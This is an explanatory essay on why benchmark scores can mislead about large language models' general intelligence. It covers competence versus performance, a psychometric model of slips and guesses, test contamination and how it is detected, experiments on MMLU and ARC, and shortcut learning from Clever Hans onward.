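# False negatives and false positives in testing large language models for general intelligence

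## What it means for a test to be wrong about a model

Researchers judge large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, mainly by giving them tests. Developers publish test scores with almost every new model, and many readers take the scores as evidence about general intelligence, the broad capacity that people have to deal with many kinds of problems, including new ones. From these scores, readers may wrongly conclude that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. Both mistakes arise because models take tests differently from people.

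### How a language model takes a test

Most tests of language models are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes one as a set of problems with their answers. One very large benchmark, MMLU, tests academic knowledge with over 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026).

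Before a model can process a question, software cuts the text into tokens (whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a number, so the model doesn't receive the letters themselves. From these numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) treat this direct intake of text as a sense that humans lack. They add that it loses information, as models' trouble with spelling shows.

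Many current models also write out their working before they answer, in what are called reasoning tokens or "thinking" tokens. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing more of them gives it more computation to use on the problem. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites an experiment in which a larger budget of reasoning tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. The tester usually sets this budget or accepts the developer's default.

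The harness is the software that presents a test to a model, keeps its history and passes on its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent of this type as a model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and repeats the cycle until the task is done. A model with a calculator in its harness can get sums right that it would get wrong alone.

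### Performance, ability and the two errors

Performance is what a model scores on a given test under given conditions. Ability is the general capacity the test is meant to measure, which linguists and psychologists mostly call competence. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of the language in actual situations. Performance would mirror competence only in an ideal speaker who was never distracted, never forgot anything and never made errors. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer from it the rules the speaker has mastered.

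Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, and his human examples show why it is needed. English speakers easily follow a sentence about a dog who bit a cat. If two or three more clauses are nested inside it, they can no longer follow it, because they run out of working memory even though they know the grammar. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language. An observer who records only whether the listener understood can't tell the two failures apart.

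Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one by removing whatever might be hiding it and testing again. Babies drop their favourite toys, which suggests that they do not know that unsupported objects fall, but they might also drop them because they control their hands poorly. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, and Firestone concludes that they had known about gravity all along. A new test can also suggest that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to speak, possibly because it has the wrong vocal tract, so a research project tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone writes that, after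 this result, one might feel safer in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

A false negative is the mistaken conclusion, drawn from a test, that a model lacks an ability it has, and a false positive is the mistaken conclusion that it has an ability it lacks. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the first with a student who knows the material but fails the exam out of anxiety, and the second with a student who knows nothing but passes by cheating.

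Both marks are accurate, since the anxious student's paper does contain few right answers and the cheat's contains many. The error is the teacher's conclusion that the first student never learned the subject and the second one did. A single result can support both a true conclusion and a false one. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly but writes the sum in words, and the scoring program accepts only digits. Its score of zero is good evidence that it did not follow the answer format, but poor evidence about its arithmetic. The format here is a task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

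Roitblat points out that inferring a general method from a passed test affirms the consequent. A model that solves problems by a general method will pass, but so will a model whose method works only on that test. It is the same fallacy to reason that a model without an ability will fail, so a model that failed must lack the ability. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study people guard against both inferences, while those who study language models guard almost only against the first. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to resist people's tendency to see human qualities in machines. Their criticism implies that a failure needs an explanation before it counts as proof that an ability is missing. It does not justify presuming hidden abilities, since most failures of most systems do reflect a missing ability.

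Millière and Rathkopf define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This avoids any talk of what a program "knows", but it depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. If they could include a prompt that contains the answer, every model would have every ability. Roitblat raises a realistic version of this problem, citing a study in which Goh and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of physicians. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model on its own, whereas the physicians who used the model wrote their prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat thinks the difference in intelligence came from the people who wrote the better prompt. He may overstate this, because a prompt can only draw out what the model is able to compute. But the example shows that evaluators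 who remove obstacles for a model have to stop before their help begins to do the task.

### Why one score cannot separate the errors

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests, has a simple equation for the relation between ability and score:

P(correct) = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)g

Here c is the share of tasks that the model has the ability to do. The slip rate, s, is the share of those tasks that it gets wrong. The guess rate, g, is the share of the remaining tasks that it gets right by chance, from memory or through a shortcut (a pattern that yields right answers without the ability). The first term counts the right answers that come from ability, and the second counts the rest.

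The equation is the DINA model from psychometrics (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), averaged over tasks. The model describes one test question at a time. A test-taker who has every skill the question requires answers it correctly with probability 1 − s, and one who lacks at least one of those skills does so with probability g. Although g is called the "guess" parameter, it can cover more than guessing. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), which applies the model to physics tests, uses the term for guessing "or other factors". Liu and colleagues have fitted the DINA model to the responses of 2,765 language models to 903 hard mathematics problems.

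Two hypothetical models take a multiple-choice test with four options, so a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time (g = 0.25). Model A has the ability to do 60% of the tasks (c = 0.60), but something in the format makes it slip on 30% of those (s = 0.30). Model B has the ability to do 36% of the tasks (c = 0.36) and never slips (s = 0).

| Out of 100 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, answers correctly | 42 | 36 |
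| Has the ability, answers wrongly (slip) | 18 | 0 |
| Lacks the ability, answers correctly (guess) | 10 | 16 |
| Lacks the ability, answers wrongly | 30 | 48 |
| Score | 52% | 52% |

An evaluator who takes 52% as the share of tasks within each model's ability puts A 8 points too low and B 16 points too high. The models also differ in how often a single answer is misleading. A has the ability to do 18 of the 48 tasks it got wrong, so more than a third of its wrong answers are false negatives, while none of B's are. Guesses account for 16 of B's 52 right answers and 10 of A's 52, so a right answer from B is weaker evidence of ability.

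The usual correction for guessing does not rescue the evaluator. It subtracts the guess rate from the score and rescales the rest, (0.52 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), which gives 36% for both models. For B that is exactly right. For A it turns an error of 8 points into one of 24, because the correction assumes that nobody slips. Solving the equation for ability shows how much room is left:

c = (P − g) / (1 − s − g)

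With a score of 52% and a guess rate of 25%, c can be anything from 0.36, if the model never slips, to 1, if it has the ability for every task but slips on 48% of them. If the guess rate is also unknown, as it normally is when the model may have seen the questions in training, c can be as low as zero, because a model with no relevant ability could get the same score by remembering 52% of the answers. One score gives one equation with three unknowns, so estimating c requires a second measurement that changes s or g but not c. Retesting A and B in a different format might provide one.

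The equation treats ability as something a model either has or lacks for each task, though many abilities come in degrees. The version that Liu and colleagues use also assumes that each question has the same slip and guess rates for every model. Models A and B violate that assumption because they slip at different rates on the same test. A common slip rate may be a fair approximation for students who have sat many similar exams, but language models differ in how they split up text and in how long they may work before answering. If an answer format causes errors in one model but not another, an analysis with common rates will tend to record the difference as a difference in skill.

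### Why general intelligence makes both errors likelier

An evaluator can sometimes test every case of a narrow ability. For example, there are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a model can attempt them all. The results would show how it does on every problem, though not whether it had memorised the products. General intelligence has no complete list of tasks, so an evaluator has to generalise from a sample, and any quirk in the sample affects the conclusion about the model's general intelligence.

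Human intelligence tests have always had this problem, but people's similarity to one another limited it. In the early twentieth century, the Paris schools asked Alfred Binet to find pupils who would need help. He and Theodore Simon could not observe intelligence directly, so they looked for signs of it that were easy to score, such as language skills and memory. Vocabulary is a useful sign in children who grow up with the same language, because those who know many words tend to do well at other things. As Roitblat points out, a language model's designer fixes its vocabulary, and training on huge collections of text can raise its score on any such sign without improving the abilities that the sign indicated in children.

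Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, identifies two assumptions that testers make about people and cannot yet make about AI systems. One is that a test-taker cannot have memorised vast amounts of text related to the questions. The other is that someone who answers a question correctly will apply that understanding in new situations. When either assumption fails, the guess rate rises, and so does the risk of a false positive.

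Differences in how people and machines take in a test can make slips more frequent. Firestone notes that human vision is sharp at the centre and blurred towards the edges, while a machine may process the whole image at the same sharpness, so a person and a program given the same photograph may be working from different pictures. The program must also often choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person may answer freely. The gap is wider with written questions, because a text-only model receives a puzzle laid out for the eye, such as a grid or a row of letters, as a string of tokens.

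Tests of working memory, the capacity to hold and rearrange information for a short time, can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. A person who hears a string of digits and must repeat it has to keep it in mind. A model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of working memory in a model than in a person. Conversely, Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once, with no reasoning tokens, to a student who has to do a mathematics problem mentally but succeeds immediately when given pen and paper.

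Roitblat concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, but his argument shows only that a machine's score does not mean what the same score would mean for a human. An evaluator who knows which assumptions have failed can sometimes repair the test, as the psychologists did for infants who could not control their hands. Burnell and colleagues recommend using unpublished tasks to guard against memorisation, and testing each ability in a variety of formats, because a task's structure can raise or lower scores. Varying the formats only partly solves the problem, because if one test in a battery overstates a model's ability and another understates it, the average may look reasonable even though both scores are wrong.

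### Three working definitions of general intelligence

To call a conclusion false, an evaluator needs to say what the ability in question is, and researchers define general intelligence in different ways.

François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. Skill alone counts for little under this definition, since a developer can produce it with enough practice material. Two models with the same benchmark score may therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one saw a thousand times more examples, and an evaluator can't detect this from the scores without knowing about the training. Chollet's own test, the ARC puzzles, is meant to keep practice from helping. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs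 of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure what a system can do now, regardless of the resources used to build it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. They base the details on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The definition has ten components, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed, and each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the capacity to retain new information.

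The total score has drawn more criticism than its separate components. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. The system still gets 9 points out of 100 for its speed, as though speed could make up for being unable to retain anything between sessions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a problem more directly related to false negatives, which is that the definition does not specify whether showing an ability only when prompted is enough. If a model plans well only when instructed to plan, evaluators will therefore disagree about whether its failure without the instruction is a false negative or a correct finding.

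Google DeepMind's taxonomy, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts but divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties such as perception, attention, learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties. The framework has no overall score. For each faculty, it shows where a system falls in the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Under this framework, a system that falls below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness.

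Burnell and colleagues want to assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, because users interact with the whole system and developers often do not disclose how its parts work. They accept that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also recognize that a tool can invalidate a particular test. For example, if a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, its score measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers.

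A model may solve a well-known logic puzzle by reproducing the solution from its training data. Chollet would give this almost no credit, because the model acquired no new skill. Hendrycks and colleagues could credit it as retrieval from memory but not as on-the-spot reasoning, which they reserve for problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. The DeepMind taxonomy is harder to apply, because it focuses on what a system accomplishes rather than how, yet its entry on reasoning typically excludes automatic pattern matching. An evaluator who follows that entry has to find out how the model reached the solution, which the score does not show.

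## The case that memorised answers inflate scores

A score does not show how a model reached its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described an extreme case of this problem, a machine that can reply sensibly to anything a person types but understands none of it.

Block imagines a list of every sequence of sentences that someone could type within an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers goes through it and stores in a machine the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour. Block says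 the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

Block also gives the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he can play well. Block concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on what produced it.

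Block's machine would be too large to build. By his own rough figures, an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, each of which could be any of 10^15 meaningful ones. That makes 10^1500 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But size matters when evaluating real models. No computer could store a table of replies for an hour of open conversation, but one could easily store the answers to a benchmark. The right answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the whole answer key to MMLU fits into about four kilobytes. A model must also recognise the questions, which takes more room, but current models have billions of adjustable numbers in which to store what they learn.

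Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability, partly because models can memorise the answers. Tests enter the training data soon after publication, he writes, and models are large enough to memorise much of that data. Even a model that has not memorised the answers can pick up regularities peculiar to one test. Developers also have an incentive to let this happen, since record scores bring publications and press coverage. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores on the part they practised but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. He cites an experiment in which further training on the practice portions of several reading and question-answering tests doubled models' scores on those tests, though training on some of the tests lowered scores on others.

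In the psychometric equation, memorised answers raise the guess rate. Suppose a model can do half the tasks on a four-option test, never slips and guesses blindly at the rest. It scores 62.5%. If it has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions, it scores 70%. The gain is only 7.5 points because the model could already do half of the memorised questions and would have guessed a quarter of the others correctly. A strong model therefore gains less from the same contamination than a weak one.

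### How test answers reach a model

Training adjusts a model so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. If a test question and its answer appear in that text several times, the model learns to continue the question with the answer.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists the usual ways that test questions get into training data. Programs that collect web pages for training may download the benchmark's own files, with questions and answers side by side. They may also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the same questions in other words. The examples of good answers that developers later train the model on may resemble test items. A developer may also include the test on purpose to get a better score.

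Developers try to filter test items out of training data, but Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, note that bugs have made such filters fail and that some developers apply them only to selected benchmarks. A filter that looks for exact wording also misses paraphrases and translations. Keeping a test private avoids most of these problems, but testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company's computers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, acknowledge that this creates some risk of leakage for their "semi-private" puzzles, and they keep another set fully private.

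### Dense sampling

Developers may be able to train a model for a private test set even if nobody leaks it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC puzzles, explains how. A developer has a model invent new puzzles in the style of the published ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, which is easy with ARC because an output grid is either right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the cycle, possibly until it has covered millions of puzzles. The Foundation calls this a dense sampling of the task space. If the private puzzles resemble the published ones, nearly every private puzzle will then be similar to one in the training data, even though the model has never seen the test.

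Roitblat had imagined a cruder version of dense sampling, in which a program generates every grid pattern that fits ARC's design rules and people label each one with its transformation. Taken literally, this would be as impossible in practice as building Block's machine, because a single 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways. But dense sampling needs only enough puzzles that the model has practised something similar to each new one.

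The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened to the first two versions of its test, by accident or design. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length before answering. Models receive the test's coloured grids as digits, and the Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or explain which digit stands for which colour. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning, which matches the colour code ARC uses.

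This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, because a model could not infer from a grid of digits that 3 is green. It is weaker evidence of dense sampling, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and a model could have learned the colour code from them or from people's discussions of them. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped. They do report that one team, from the chip company Nvidia, openly relied on training with large numbers of generated puzzles. It won their 2025 competition with a score of 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The method clearly helps competitors, but at that scale it did not come close to solving the test.

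As a remedy, the Foundation proposes making private tasks differ in kind from anything published. This makes a high score more convincing but a low score harder to interpret, because unfamiliar tasks may also bring unfamiliar task demands.

### How researchers look for contamination

The simplest way to check whether a model may have memorised a test is to search its training data for the test's wording. Software cuts each question into runs of, say, eight words and counts how many of those runs also occur in the training text. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders search the web instead, which shows only what a model could have read. The search misses paraphrases because they share few eight-word runs with the original. It also flags questions that quote a famous speech, even if no one ever posted the questions online.

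Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a long random code, into every file of a test. Developers can then remove any page that contains the string from their training data. If they don't, the model may be able to complete the string from its first few characters, which it could hardly do by luck. But people who copy a question into a forum post usually omit the string, so a model can train on the questions even if the string never appears in its training data. A model can also learn the string from a page that mentions it but contains none of the questions.

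Testers can also cut off a test item partway and ask the model for the rest. If the model reproduces a long and unusual ending word for word, the item was almost certainly in its training data. Reproducing a short, predictable ending doesn't show this, since the model could have guessed it. A model that fails the test may still have learned the answer without being able to recite the question.

Oren and colleagues found a way to get firmer evidence from the order of the questions. In many tests the order is arbitrary, so that question 12 could just as well have been question 700. A model that has never seen the test file has no reason to find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file has learned to predict each question from those before it, and should prefer the published order. To measure this preference, the researchers divide the test into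 blocks of neighbouring questions and compute for each block

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text of the block. If the model has not seen the file, s should be zero on average. The researchers check with a standard statistical test whether it is higher than chance would allow, and they can choose in advance what rate of false alarms to accept.

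They tried the method on a small model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. Each set had around 1,000 questions and was repeated between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every test set that occurred at least ten times, and sometimes one that occurred only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination.

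*MEGAVERSE* (2023), an evaluation of models in many languages, reports a very different result from the same method. All the models tested, which had about 7 billion parameters, showed contamination except the base version of Google's Gemma. The version of Gemma that Google had trained further to follow instructions did show contamination, which would fit test material entering during that further training.

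The item-order test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. It misses questions that reached the model one at a time through forum posts, or in a shuffled file. It can also wrongly flag a model that was not trained on the file if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because several questions about the same passage are grouped together. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the file, but not how much this raised its score.

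Comparing a model's scores on tests released before and after its training data ends gives some evidence of whether memorised answers inflate scores. Fodor cites a study of the GPT-3 series that attributes an advantage of about 20 percentage points on older benchmarks to exposure during training. But test makers usually try to make each new benchmark harder than the last, which lowers scores on later tests even if no model has memorised anything.

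To check for memorised answers, researchers can write a twin of an old test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, the company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and called the twin GSM1k. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. Both the result and the models are old, but the result shows that a contaminated test need not inflate a model's score. The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in existing problems, raises separate questions about what a failure means.

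On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of published physics questions but only 26% of new questions generated by a program. Fodor treats the gap as a measure of contamination, but the two scores alone can't rule out that it arose because the generated questions required more calculation.

### Three experiments on MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar applied several of these ideas to one benchmark, MMLU, and six models released in 2024 and 2025. For the first experiment, they drew nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening of each question. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate was highest in science and mathematics, at 18.1%, and lowest in the humanities, at 10.3%. Philosophy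 reached 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

Reddy M and Karmakar also state that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores and 5.4 points in science and mathematics. They calculated these figures by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing models' answers. The formula gives the largest gains to the most accurate models, although a model that can already answer a question has the least to gain from having seen it.

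The second experiment tested whether models depend on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used different words, and the other described the question's main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

In the third experiment, the researchers returned to the 513 questions and asked the models to restore missing text. In one task, they hid a wrong answer option and told the model which option was correct. The model succeeded if its version shared at least half of its words or word parts with the original. In the other task, they blanked out a long word in the question and asked the model to supply it exactly. On average, models succeeded at at least one task for 72.5% of the questions.

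| Model | Original questions | Reworded | Indirect | Hidden option restored | Missing word restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
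| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

Reddy M and Karmakar read the results of the second experiment as a sign that models had memorised the wording of the questions. The results for Llama and Qwen, which lost 13 to 15 points on both kinds of rewriting, fit that explanation best. But with an indirect description, the model must first work out what the question is about, and the paper reports no check that people find the versions equally hard. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only model that did not lose accuracy on either. It may have left out details that it could fill in and the others could not.

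The paper highlights law and ethics, where accuracy was 19.8 points lower on the indirect questions. But its results by subject imply an average accuracy of 66.0% on the original questions, while its results by model give 61.5%, though both should cover the same answers. Until someone explains the difference, the figures for single subjects are unreliable.

The 72.5% in the third experiment is not a contamination rate either. Reddy M and Karmakar compare it with the success of random guessing, which is close to zero, but a language model is built to predict missing words. If a question asks which gas plants absorb and shows the options carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen, a model might well propose hydrogen for the fourth. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that every question in one MMLU subject has the same four options, so anyone who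 sees three can work out the last. The experiment needed a control group of questions that no model could have seen. Without one, the best evidence is the rate at which models restored a hidden wrong option word for word. That averaged 14.2%, and even this includes some options that were easy to predict.

DeepSeek-R1's results may contain a false negative. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and restored no missing word exactly in 513 attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that it had memorised the ideas in the questions but not their wording. But many of the missing words must have been easy to guess from context, since the other models restored half or more of them. A fault in the test software would be a simpler explanation. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and software that cut it off early or extracted the answer from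 the wrong part of the output would produce similar results.

The experiments do agree on the order of the four broad subject areas, with science and mathematics first for both web matches and restored options. The paper presents this as confirmation from independent methods. The agreement gives the paper's view some support, though options in science and mathematics may also be easier to predict.

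### Do models answer memorised questions better?

Contrary to the assumption behind this case, Xu and colleagues found that models did worse on MMLU questions they had memorised. They gave three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) the name of the benchmark, a few sample items and a question, and counted the question as memorised if the model reproduced its answer options exactly. By this test, each model had memorised between 909 and 982 of the 14,006 questions. The models' accuracy was on average 47.2% lower on these questions than on the rest.

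One possible explanation is that the memorised questions were harder. Xu and colleagues reject it because few of those questions appear in MMLU-Pro, a later benchmark that kept the more difficult part of MMLU. This evidence is indirect, since a question could be left out of MMLU-Pro for other reasons. The models could also recite the answer options, but nobody had shown that they could recite which option was right, and memorising the options alone would not help a model choose the right one.

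The finding therefore does not show that memorisation lowers scores or leaves them unchanged. To test that, researchers would have to compare two copies of a model, one trained with the test and one without. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment closer to this design. Zhou and colleagues deliberately exposed small models to test material, and the models could then outscore larger ones, which shows that exposure can inflate a score. However, Xu and colleagues show that an evaluator cannot find the inflated answers by checking which questions a model can recite.

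Their own rewriting experiment also conflicts with that of Reddy M and Karmakar. They had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Qwen, reduce each question to the thing it asks about, the property it asks for and any necessary background. Each model then answered the original and rewritten versions of its questions. The published counts imply that GPT-4o's accuracy went from 91% to 90%, and Qwen's from 89% to 92%. If the models had relied heavily on the original wording, their accuracy should have fallen more. However, each model was shown the correct answer while rewriting and discarded the questions it judged unsuitable, which probably favoured the new versions. Neither study had one model rewrite the questions, people confirm that the new versions were equally hard, and then other models answer them.

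### Problems without a known answer

Memorisation cannot explain a correct answer to a new problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and Chollet and colleagues report that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on those of 2025. They also report that AI solved every problem at that year's ICPC, a university programming contest. The systems had surely trained on similar problems, but they could not have memorised the answers to these.

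A problem that no one has solved is a stricter test than one whose answer is kept secret, because there is no existing answer to memorise. Both ARC reports mention a quantum physics result from late 2025 that the physicist Steve Hsu described as new. He obtained it with a system in which one part proposed steps and another checked them. The example is more persuasive because the people who cite it also hold that ARC scores partly reflect exposure to ARC data. The ARC Prize Foundation says that current reasoning models can adapt to new tasks to some extent, but only in fields that their training covers well and where a program can check the results.

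Memory can still contribute to such a result. A model may combine two published methods that nobody had thought to combine, and experts disagree about how much credit that deserves. A problem may also count as unsolved because those tracking it overlooked an old paper. A model trained on that paper could reproduce its solution and appear to have made a discovery, so claims of novelty require a thorough literature search.

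Fodor objects that FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, assesses only the final number and not the reasoning. Keeping the problems private guards against memorised answers, but a model might still guess the number. Guessing is much harder when the model must give a full proof, because a reader or a proof-checking program can examine every step.

One new solution shows that a system can do more than look up answers. It does not correct the system's score on MMLU, because the system may still have memorised answers to old problems. It also does not show how often the system succeeds, unless the researchers publish the problems it failed to solve.

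## The case that shortcuts and guessing inflate scores

Keeping a test secret stops a model from memorising its answers, but a new question can still contain a clue that gives its answer away. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that Germans hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. He solved sums, read clocks and identified the composers of pieces of music, tapping his hoof to give a number or choose an option. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's account of her 2025 lecture, retells the story. Observers first suspected that the trainer was passing him the answers. But Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and a German board studied him and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

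In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse Hans answered questions by watching the questioner's face for slight changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes unconsciously, and Pfungst could not hide his own even when he tried. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when he could not see the questioner's face.

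Both controls removed the cue, but the one in which the questioner didn't know the answer is easier to interpret. A horse that can't see the questioner might do badly because it is confused. When only the questioner's knowledge changes, the horse hears the same question in the same surroundings, so a horse that could add would still get the sum right.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) described the same problem in machines. A shortcut is a learned rule that scores well on a standard test but fails under other conditions. A memorised answer helps only with a question the model has seen, whereas a shortcut also works on new questions that contain the same cue, and fails when the cue is removed. A private test set therefore gives little protection against shortcuts if its questions were written in the same way as the public ones. Models also use shortcuts outside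 question-and-answer tests, and sometimes solve grid puzzles by rules that the puzzles' designers did not intend.

A control that removes a cue may also remove something else. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012, a second group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill. When they moved the bouncing to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first group's lead author replied that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. A 2024 replication by 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks AI research has too few exchanges like this one.

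### Correcting for chance

A model can also get right answers by guessing. If its score is p on questions with k options, the usual correction for chance sets the guess rate at 1/k and estimates the share of questions within its ability as

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60%. The same score on ten-option questions becomes 67%. Blind guessing averages zero on both tests after the correction, so evaluators can compare tests with different numbers of options.

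The correction does not account for informed guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a four-option test and can rule out two options on each of the others. It will guess half of the others correctly and score 70%. The correction again gives 60%, well above the 40% the model knows. The result is the same whether the model ruled out those options because it knows something about the subject or because they were shorter than the rest. Most teachers would give some credit only in the first case.

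The formula also assumes a single attempt. Fodor describes RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning assignments that shows test-takers how their preliminary solutions score. People had little time to use this feedback within the eight-hour limit, but models could quickly try many slightly different solutions and raise their scores by brute force.

### Withholding part of the task

Researchers find out how much informed guessing a test allows by withholding something a test-taker should need, such as the question. The model's score on what remains is called a partial-input baseline. If this score is well above chance, the remaining text contains clues to the answer. This method is the reverse of Pfungst's, which removed the cue and left the task intact.

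The method became well known through tests in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*) and Poliak and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*) trained models on the second sentence alone, and on several of these tests the models did much better than chance. The people who wrote the sentences had left cues in them. For example, they often used negative words such as "nobody" to write contradictions, so a model could learn to associate such words with contradiction.

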